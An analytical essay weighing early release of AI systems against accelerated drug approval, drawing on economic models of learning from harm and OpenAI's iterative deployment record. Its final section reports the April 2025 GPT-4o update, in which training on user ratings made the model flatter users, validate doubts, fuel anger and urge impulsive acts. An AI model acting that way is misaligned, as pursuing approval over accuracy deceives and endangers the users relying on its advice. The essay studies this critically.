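# Exposing Current Users to AI Risk So That Later Systems Improve Sooner: The Arguments and the Record of Accelerated Drug Approval

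## The argument for early release and the questions to ask of it

AI developers often release systems before they know everything that can go wrong. Some developers and economists defend this practice, arguing that real use reveals faults that testing misses, so early release makes later systems better sooner. But the harms and benefits can fall on different people. *Current users* use a system, or take a drug, while its makers are still finding out its risks. *Later users* get the improved version, or escape a harmful one, because of what happened to the people before them. *Third parties*, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, never chose to use the system. People in medicine have debated the same trade-off for decades. Since 1992, the United States has had a legal route called accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that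 the drugs help patients.

Finding out about harms by releasing a system and watching what happens is *learning by deployment*. The economist Joshua Gans, who has modelled it, calls it learning by doing, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own stepwise version iterative deployment. The alternative is *lab learning*, meaning tests and research without a public release. The argument for learning by deployment has four steps:

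1. Some harms appear only in real use.
2. Earlier use brings those harms to light earlier.
3. Earlier discovery allows earlier correction, which spares more people.
4. So developers should release now.

### What the argument needs

The easiest claim to grant is that some harms appear only in real use. The effects of a new technology become evident as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic life, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. Similarly, compounds that work very well in test tubes and mice often do nothing for humans or make them worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* notes. But the argument for early release works only if lab research would have missed the particular harm at issue and if "real use" means release to the public. A clinical trial is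 also real use, with a limited number of people whom researchers select and monitor. Researchers might learn from a trial much of what they would learn from a public launch, with far less exposure to risk.

Earlier use reveals harms earlier only if somebody looks for them and can tell what caused them. In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy who were as alike as possible, kept them on the same rations and gave each of six pairs a different remedy. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week. If Lind had given fruit to whoever wanted it, those sailors might have recovered because they had healthier berths or milder cases. Offering new drugs to willing patients without trials has the same problem. Hundreds or thousands might take a drug before anyone knew reliably whether it helped, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.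 Release can also make trials harder to run. Once a cancer drug is on sale, patients may refuse to join a trial that could put them in the comparison group, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page on *Project Confirm*, its public record of cancer drugs sold on early evidence. Some harms also take a long time to appear. The world has more than fifty years of experience with running nuclear reactors but very little with storing their waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

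Discovering a fault early protects later users only if someone corrects it, and Lind's contemporaries largely ignored his results. Someone must have the power and the motive to fix the fault, and what was learned must still apply to the systems those later users will have.

Suppose a fault injures one user in a thousand, and nobody spots the pattern until fifty people are hurt. About 50,000 people will have used the system before the fault is found, whether it launches this year or in three years. Early release therefore moves those fifty injuries forward without reducing their number. It spares people if the lesson carries over to other systems, or if a later launch would have been so much larger and faster that far more than fifty people would have been hurt before anyone reacted. But a developer who waits may find the fault in the laboratory, before it injures anyone.

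Even if all the factual claims are true, the conclusion "release now" also requires the moral premise, missing from the four steps, that a gain to later users can justify a loss to current ones. People commonly present research ethics as rejecting this trade, because it protects each participant even when harming a few would bring new treatments to a great many. Utilitarianism, by contrast, seems to recommend speed. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* starts from this contrast.

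### Whether current users gain or lose

In many releases, nobody has to settle whether current users may be put at risk to benefit later ones, because the early version already serves its users better than what they have. An experimental cancer drug can be dangerous and still be worth trying for a patient who has no better option. Philosophers say that taking it is in the patient's interest *ex ante*, meaning judged on what anyone could know beforehand. Some patients will still be harmed, but the release would be defensible even without the lessons it provides for later users.

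The case is different when the developer has reason to expect that the early version will leave its users worse off and that only later users will gain. Giving someone an option that does not look best for them now, in order to learn something useful for others, is called *exploration*. The clearest medical example is a drug's first test in humans, where healthy volunteers swallow a single dose so that researchers can see whether people tolerate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the term *net risk* for risk that a person's own prospective benefit does not make up for. Lind imposed such a risk on two of his sailors when he gave them seawater, which he strongly believed was bad for scurvy, to test whether he was right.

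Only exploration requires a sacrifice from current users, so only exploration has to be justified by the benefits to later users. Defenders of early release often treat the two situations as one, arguing that the product helps people today and that everyone will learn from its failures. Those are separate defences, and each needs its own evidence.

Telling the situations apart requires comparing each person's outcome with the best alternative they could have had. In a trial of a cheap drug against a more effective, expensive one, patients on the cheap drug can be better off than with no treatment but worse off than they might have been on the other drug. Likewise, an AI system's medical advice may be better than none but worse than the advice of the nurse whom the user would otherwise have phoned. A release can also be worth the risk for most users but not for a vulnerable minority, and third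 parties bear the risk without any benefit from use.

How remote the benefit is also matters. Almost nobody objects when a healthy adult gives a kidney to a sibling, but people worry more when the recipient is a stranger. They worry more still when the benefit depends on studies that haven't been run yet, a regulator's approval, a willing manufacturer and a price that patients can pay. When people promise that today's failures will improve some future AI system, the benefit is often just as remote.

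### The control dilemma and the reply of small steps

Waiting can also make a technology harder to control, a problem described by the British scholar David Collingridge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and since named after him. While a technology is young, society can still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that Collingridge also blamed competition, which narrows the options under consideration and makes influential people less critical.

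Defenders of early release can cite the Collingridge dilemma in support, since people learn about a system from early use while it is still easy to change. But releasing it to hundreds of millions of people also entrenches it sooner. Whether early release eases or worsens the dilemma depends largely on the size of the release.

The classic reply is to proceed by small, reversible steps. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch the effects, adjust and repeat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that large reforms touching many institutions at once make it too difficult to tell which change caused which effect. The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the practical advantages of small steps in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), in a passage that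 Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) reproduces. He argued that policymakers learn from past steps what similar steps will probably do, need not make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, can test their earlier predictions with each new step, and can repair mistakes quickly. The blog, which covers US defence procurement, contrasts this approach with the F-35 fighter programme. It argues that officials in 2001 would probably not have gone ahead had they known how the programme would turn out, yet the programme survives every challenge.

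The reply works only for steps that are small and reversible. Collingridge advised preferring technologies with a low *control cost*, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken, and avoiding any decision that cannot be taken incrementally. AI systems differ considerably in control cost, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that strangers have downloaded. Genus and Stirling also object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how such people could gain real influence, and that small steps are poorly suited to problems, such as climate change, that seem to demand fast and sweeping action.

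Popper set a limit that people who borrow his method tend to leave out. In *Utopia and Violence*, he wrote that "No generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He was criticizing planners who impose misery now for an ideal society that may never arrive, and he wanted politics to fight concrete evils instead. Sparing later users a known kind of injury is closer to fighting a concrete evil than to building a utopia, so the remark does not settle whether early release is justified. Still, trial and error as Popper understood it does not permit treating the people in the trial as expendable.

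### Accelerated approval as the comparison

Accelerated approval puts into law the exchange between current and later users that defenders of early AI release describe. Patients get early access to a drug whose benefit is uncertain, and its maker must find out whether it works. Medicine has more than thirty years of results from this arrangement. The FDA ordinarily lets a company sell a drug after trials that measure a real benefit to patients or a well-studied stand-in for one. For a serious or life-threatening disease, it may accept an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of what patients care about, if that effect is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". It may also accept an early clinical result. In cancer the usual surrogate is tumour shrinkage, whereas patients want a longer or better life. The maker must then run a *confirmatory trial* to find out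 whether the drug delivers that benefit. The drug gets traditional approval if it does, and otherwise the company or the FDA may withdraw it. In *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, the FDA acknowledges that patients may be exposed to the risks of a drug that is never shown to benefit them, and that the smaller or shorter trials behind these approvals may reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. For cancer drugs whose benefit is confirmed, the median time to confirmation is about three years.

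The comparison is limited, most plainly because a drug needs permission before sale and most AI systems do not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) contrasts the iPhone, which Apple could launch when it liked, with a revolutionary cancer drug, for which society would have insisted on a decade of trials. The FDA can therefore attach duties to a drug's approval, but no authority can do the same for most AI before release. A drug also endangers mainly the patient who takes it, and doctors usually know at least what kinds of harm to look for, whereas a technology can injure bystanders or whole communities, sometimes in ways nobody anticipated. Finally, a confirmatory trial commonly has a randomly chosen comparison group, which a developer reading through user complaints lacks.

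### Sixteen conditions and five questions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a more general standard in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a known design. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, and he asks when such an experiment is acceptable. A Dutch research project took the same approach from 2011 to 2016. According to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, supporters and opponents of a technology both tend to treat its introduction as a one-off decision, when it is better understood as a continuing experiment.

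To build his framework, van de Poel reviewed the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule, three codes for research on human beings. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics (do no harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just), then adapted the results to technology, where there is often no single experimenter and no list of subjects. Some of the sixteen resulting conditions are close to the medical originals, while others, such as the requirement to scale up deliberately, come from Popper, Collingridge and other advocates of small steps.

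Sixteen conditions are a lot to use when comparing actual cases, so the table groups them under five questions. These questions are not van de Poel's, and they cut across his four principles.

| Question | Conditions in van de Poel's framework |
|---|---|
| Could the developer have learned this another way? | No other reasonable means exist for learning about the risks and benefits |
| Did the exposed people know, and could they refuse? | Subjects have the relevant information; democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment; subjects can influence how it runs; subjects can withdraw |
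| Who bore the harm, and who gained? | Social benefits are reasonable to expect; vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or profit particularly; hazards and benefits fall fairly; harm is reversible or, failing that, earns compensation |
| Was the follow-up binding? | Someone monitors data and risks, with care for privacy; responsibilities for running, evaluating and stopping the experiment are clear |
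| Could anyone stop the release? | Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop it; they contain risks as far as is reasonable; they scale up deliberately; they keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in; they avoid experiments that undermine resilience |

Van de Poel thinks individual consent is often unworkable for technology, so he replaces it with approval by a democratic body, with a right to withdraw as a safeguard against the majority. For follow-up, he asks for monitoring and clear responsibilities but does not mention legal force in either condition. The word "binding" comes from drug law, where the duty to run a confirmatory trial is a condition of sale.

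His condition on benefits is deliberately weak. It requires only that social benefits be reasonable to expect, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. A release can therefore meet this condition even if every current user loses, provided that society gains in the end. The conditions on fair distribution and on vulnerable people have to rule out such a release, so an assessment needs to identify who was harmed and who gained as well as the totals.

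Van de Poel treats each of the sixteen conditions as a duty that holds unless a weightier moral reason overrides it, and he expects the list to be revised with experience. This leaves open which conditions, if any, a developer may never set aside. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions raises this difficulty and also a practical one, which is that society has mostly let the market decide what is legitimate for digital products. In 2016 the blog could name only self-driving cars as an area where a deliberately experimental approach was clearly taking hold, and developers of those cars could hardly overlook the danger.

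## Two economic models of learning from harm

Economists have modeled how quickly society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Of two models written with AI in mind, one supports delay and the other often supports speed. They differ mainly in whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A *disaster* occurs if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools may be unable to remove chatbots once students rely on them, even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

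Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the model's numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, lowers this to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

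A planner who wants the greatest total welfare compares the extra output each sector would gain by switching now with the sector's expected loss. That loss is the damage the sector would suffer if it were stuck with a harmful technology, multiplied by the probabilities of getting stuck and of disaster striking soon. As the danger falls and the new technology's advantage grows, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage. Adoption therefore begins slowly and speeds up later. If half the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

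That figure is for a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the potential damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more in the total, so a short delay matters relatively little. The result holds only when the damage exceeds the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

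These conclusions depend on the assumption that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so the planner would learn just as much if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, or that it might increase the risk.

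### Learning by deployment

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the planner learns only if people use the technology. He argues that laboratory tests can reveal AI's direct effects but not how people will change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but have much broader effects once deployed. He accepts that testing before release works for drugs and buildings, where test conditions resemble those in use.

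His model has two periods and a single planner, who chooses how much of the technology to adopt in the first. This share, x, runs from 0 for none to 1 for full adoption. Four other numbers matter:

- b is the benefit from full adoption in one period.
- d is the damage from full adoption in one period if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so the planner would never knowingly keep a harmful technology.
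- m is the probability, judged at the start, that the technology is harmful.
- D is the discount factor, the weight the planner gives to the second period relative to the first.

If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, half adoption has an even chance, and no adoption reveals nothing. A harmless technology never sets off an alarm. Silence is therefore good news, and it lowers the probability of harm from m to

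m(1 − x) / (m(1 − x) + 1 − m).

If m is 0.3, silence after half adoption lowers it to about 0.18, and silence after full adoption lowers it to zero.

Suppose that the planner can reverse adoption, and that b = 1, d = 4, D = 0.9 and m = 0.3. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If nothing could be learned, the planner would refuse, because adoption is worthwhile only if m is at most b/d, or 0.25. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth 0. If it is harmless, with probability 0.7, the second period is worth 1. After discounting, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43. Adopting nothing yields 0, so full adoption is optimal in this model even though people in the first period can expect to lose.

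In general, full release yields b − md + D(1 − m)b. This is zero or more when

m ≤ (1 + D)b / (d + Db),

which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39, with these numbers. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the threshold at 0.61. The payoff in his own proof requires a plus. At m = 0.5, for instance, full release would lose 0.55 in total.

Learning thus raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 0.25 to 0.39. Below 0.25, people in the first period can expect to gain, so the planner would release the technology even if nobody learned anything from it. The release is exploration only between 0.25 and 0.39, where the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period for the sake of later benefits.

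Gans summarizes how each kind of learning changes the case for early adoption, relative to a world without learning. He calls a planner optimistic if m is below b/d and pessimistic if m is above it.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by deployment | Adopt faster | Optimist: adopt more slowly. Pessimist: adopt faster |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimist: adopt more slowly. Pessimist: no change |

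*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by the journal Economic Policy, applies this to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A pause makes sense as a way of learning only if people can learn about the harms during it.

### When release cannot be undone

If adoption is irreversible, whatever share of the economy adopts in the first period must keep the technology in the second, even if it proves harmful. Assume that the planner moves to full adoption if no alarm sounds. The expected total is then

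(x + D)(b − md) + Dm(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is the value of adopting the technology in a share x of the economy now and everywhere later, whether or not harm appears. The second is the value of a warning. If the technology is harmful, the warning comes with probability x, and the remaining share of the economy, 1 − x, can still act on it. Under full adoption, a harmful technology is certain to produce a warning, but no part of the economy can still avoid the harm.

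With the same numbers but m = 0.2, the planner is an optimist who would adopt fully if nothing could be learned, or if adoption were reversible. If adoption is irreversible, the total is 0.2(x + 0.9) + 0.54x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.43 when x is about 0.69, compared with 0.38 for full adoption. The formula in Gans's draft gives 0.94 for the best x, but that value does not maximise the payoff from which he derives the formula.

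Irreversibility changes the advice to a pessimist much more. With m = 0.3, the best partial adoption is about 0.38, which loses 0.07 in total, while adopting nothing loses nothing. So the planner should release the technology to everyone if release is reversible and to no one if it isn't. With these numbers, a pessimist should adopt in order to learn only if m is between 0.25 and about 0.286. Gans's draft extends the range to about 0.33 because he does not compare the result with adopting nothing. The "adopt faster" in the table's irreversible column therefore applies to very few pessimists.

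Learning in the lab is also more valuable when adoption is irreversible. The optimist with m = 0.2 should adopt nothing until the lab results are in if the lab has a better than 37% chance of detecting a harmful technology.

Most technologies fall between the two extremes. A follow-up paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), notes that governments forced a switch away from leaded petrol and from refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Petrol cars, by contrast, stayed dominant for decades after people knew they polluted more than electric ones. Light-water nuclear reactors spread because the builders of nuclear submarines had chosen them, although heavy-water reactors would probably have been safer. For AI, Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends making adoption easier to undo and running more small experiments while it is still possible to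 limit the damage.

"Reversible" here means only that withdrawing the technology prevents damage in the second period. Withdrawal does not help anyone harmed in the first.

### How much exposure the learning requires

Gans's advice to run small experiments fits poorly with his reversible model. With m = 0.3, a release to less than 22% of the economy is a pure loss. Finding no harm after so small a release cannot bring the probability of harm down to 0.25, so the planner would stop whatever happened. This follows from his assumption that the chance of finding the harm equals the share of adoption. If a technology is harmful, a 1% release has only a 1% chance of revealing it.

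Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. In their model, the number of users needed to reveal the risks may be far smaller than the whole population. Below that number, the first few testers reveal the most. Releasing the system to a limited group in order to learn, which they call beta testing, then makes sense whenever full release looks harmful on present evidence and can be reversed. In Gans's example, if a trial on 1% of the population were certain to reveal the harm, the second period would still be worth 0.63, while the expected loss in the first would shrink from 0.2 to 0.002. Releasing the technology to the other 99% would add to the harm without providing any more information.

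With the same numbers, testing in a laboratory before release also gives a higher total than full release if the laboratory has a better than 75% chance of detecting a harmful technology and the only drawback of testing is the delay.

### Whether anyone notices and acts

Under full adoption in Gans's model, the planner always detects the harm, knows that the technology caused it, and withdraws the technology in time. In practice, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, harms can be hard to measure and hard to trace to a particular AI model or developer. Some harms also take longer to appear than any test lasts, so uncertainty remains even after a test goes well.

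Let q be the probability that a harmful technology is no longer in use by the second period because somebody noticed the harm, identified the cause and acted. With m = 0.3, full release yields 0.81q − 0.38, which is positive only if q is above about 47%. At q = 50%, almost all of the original gain is lost. The table changes one assumption at a time, with b = 1, d = 4, D = 0.9 and m = 0.3 throughout.

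| Decision and assumption | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone; harm always found and stopped | −0.20 | +0.63 | +0.43 |
| Release to everyone; harm stopped half the time | −0.20 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Release to everyone; no way back | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| Trial on 1%, certain to reveal the harm | −0.002 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| Release to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

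In Gans's model, the technology also stays the same in both periods, so everything learned in the first still applies in the second. AI developers, however, often replace their systems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how a company should adopt AI, distinguishes what the company learns in a pilot from what it learns in full use. Lessons from full use may be worth little later if they are tied to one brittle system, whereas a pilot designed around methods that carry over to later systems can be valuable even at a small scale. The model concerns a company's own returns, but lessons about public harm may also lose their value when a system is replaced.

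### When a seller decides

Gans presents his model, which has no sellers, as an account of what policy should aim for. In practice, companies usually make the release decisions, and they gain from sales while bearing only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that such companies adopt a risky technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. For example, AI-made disinformation could be lucrative for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A regulator can improve on this by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough.

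In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer makes the decision and is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. If the developer bears some of the harm, it may run a beta test, but on more people than a planner would allow. After the test, it may sell a product that society expects to be harmful. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that companies sometimes limit a release to learn about risks.

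Economists disagree about the remedy. In his follow-up paper, Gans favours making companies liable for the harm they cause over banning a technology in advance, because a company that expects to pay for harm will take that possibility into account. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that this works only if the company and society agree about the risks, since an optimistic company doesn't expect to pay. They would have the regulator choose between full release and a test on a limited number of users, and use the results of any test to decide whether to allow full release. If release is irreversible, their regulator would permit only products that look beneficial on present evidence, which rules out exploration.

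*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) also recommends limiting scale when a regulator doesn't know how a developer learns or what the developer wants. The regulator would cap quantity, adjust the cap as information comes in, and impose no extra tax below it.

### Who loses

The total of +0.43 is a sum over everyone, so it does not depend on who gains or loses. If the same people live through both periods, they accept an expected loss of 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.63, and the release is in their own interest, judged beforehand. If the people in the second period are entirely different, the first group can expect only the loss, but the total is still +0.43. The total is also the same whether the damage falls on users, who receive the benefit, or on third parties, who may receive none.

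The average combines two possible values for the first period: +1 if the technology is harmless and −3 if it is harmful. Withdrawing a harmful technology later does not undo the first period's loss. A RAND model of deaths from self-driving cars adds up lives in a similar way, but such a total cannot show whether later gains justify the first group's loss. Guerreiro and colleagues explicitly justify maximising total welfare on the ground that a government could then achieve any distribution it liked through transfers of money. Their result does not depend on the government making those transfers.

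Assuming a single planner also hides a conflict between countries. Gans notes that one country can learn from adoption in another. Each therefore has a reason to let another country's residents adopt first, so countries usually produce too little of this knowledge.

Reducing the damage can remove the need for a sacrifice. Gans discusses investments that would limit the damage if AI caused harm, such as better cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. If such measures halved the damage in the example from 4 to 2, the expected value of the first period would rise from −0.2 to +0.4, and the case for early release would no longer depend on gains to later users.

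## OpenAI's iterative deployment and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike the planner in Gans's model, OpenAI has products to sell, but it defends iterative deployment on much the same grounds. Iterative deployment is its practice of releasing systems in steps and using each release to make the next one safer. The company has published accounts of what it learned from several releases, including one that went badly wrong, so outsiders can judge which lessons required a public release.

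### How the policy developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before its output stopped making sense. The company withheld the full model because it feared misuse. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI first gave some news outlets access to a demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Many academic researchers thought these fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

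OpenAI kept the much more capable GPT-3 on its own computers. From June 2020 it let selected developers and researchers send requests through an online interface, which allowed it to watch for misuse and limit how much anyone could do. It kept a waiting list for most of the next two years.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from iterative deployment. Staff had prepared for political disinformation from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model for programming. They caught and stopped hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, but the purposes were much more varied than they had prepared for, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Staff had also capped the length of the model's answers because they expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot with a small number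 of customers showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

Existing safety tests also measured the risks poorly. Some covered only one harm, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although the danger was in the model's free-form writing. OpenAI built its own tests, as well as classifiers that detect content such as hate speech, and used both to improve the training data for later models.

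OpenAI learned from how people used its models, and some of the lessons applied to later systems. Only use could show how common spam for quack medicines was compared with the propaganda that staff had prepared for, even though anyone could have imagined such spam in advance. The case for releasing a model to everyone is weaker, because OpenAI learned most of this while it still controlled who got access. In 2022 it said it aimed to learn as much as possible at small scale before any larger launch.

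By 2025 OpenAI was making a broader case for releasing systems early. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do cognitive work as well as people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that "discontinuous world", today's systems offer few direct lessons about the dangerous one, so developers can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI wrote that this was why it had held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In this "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Early release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI sooner.

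OpenAI sets limits on deployment, though mostly as steps it says it may take. If a future model's risks become unacceptable even given its benefits, OpenAI expects to test ways of reducing them in secure settings. It may then give the model only to trusted users, confine it to a restricted environment, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI also says that before publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, a developer should consider what malicious people could turn the model into. The company relies on a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, for hard trade-offs.

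The company also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even if progress from one system to the next were smooth, that would show only that lessons can carry over. The general public might not have to supply them, since trusted users of the current system could supply many of the same lessons.

### Objections and replies

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's description of GPT-2's release. He helped plan that release and is the first-named author of the 2022 account. Nolan reports that Brundage replied that the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worries that if people remember GPT-2 as a needless scare, anyone who wants to delay a later release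 will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it developers will "just keep shipping".

The order of events supports Brundage, whatever OpenAI's staff believed about sudden jumps. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a similar defence in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do in public, so OpenAI released it slowly to find out while it could still switch the model off. The model turned out to do no noticeable damage. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that developers also use it to work out when to stop. He would allow bolder releases of models that a company keeps under its own control.

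He also argues that the main effects of ChatGPT's launch had little to do with learning about safety. The launch sharply increased interest in language models and spending on them, and it brought OpenAI far more capital. Developers can therefore learn something about safety from a release but have less time to apply it.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's successive systems are always that similar. By his standard, the GPT-4o update should have been an easy case, because it was a modest revision of a product already in use.

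Other critics object that users never consented. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made the case at more length in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023. He wrote that no one would take a drug company seriously if it announced that gradual release was the best way to deal with its drug's known safety problems. He would require AI companies to test first on volunteers who have given informed consent, as drug makers do. He also called the phrase "gradual iterative deployment" empty, arguing that releasing a faulty product repeatedly does nothing to fix it.

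That last charge goes too far. The 2022 account describes how OpenAI watched for misuse, ran pilots and changed its rules and tests in response. The company also tests models before release. People choose to use ChatGPT, presumably because they already find it useful, so most use is not exploration. The charge is stronger when a company changes a product without telling the people who already rely on it, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

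### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the process. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write answers, score these with several *reward signals*, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

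The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with fresher data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Users tend to rate agreeable answers well, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

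OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch, including an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
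| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some said that it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against the unease of some testers. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called wrong and the programmer Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake of the episode.

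The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not working as intended. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had the faulty version for up to five days.

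OpenAI did not say how many people used the updated model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because some of them may not have used the updated model before OpenAI withdrew it. Most of those who did would not have known about the change, since OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and did not announce them.

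Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to give expert testers more weight, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some updates it planned an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch.

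### Which lessons needed the public

OpenAI could have discovered that the update was sycophantic without launching it to the public. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and some testers had sensed a problem. But OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule allowing testers' doubts to stop a launch, both of which it could have introduced in March.

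A larger A/B test would not have helped either, because a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance, and here the error came from the measurement itself. People tend to approve of flattery, so a more flattering model scores better, and a test on ten million users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The users in the A/B test were also members of the public, so OpenAI had already exposed the public to the flattering model when it misread the result.

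A third lesson did depend on real use. OpenAI says it came to recognise how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Laboratory staff could hardly have predicted how many would. But people were already asking earlier versions for such advice, so OpenAI could have learned this from their conversations without releasing a faulty update.

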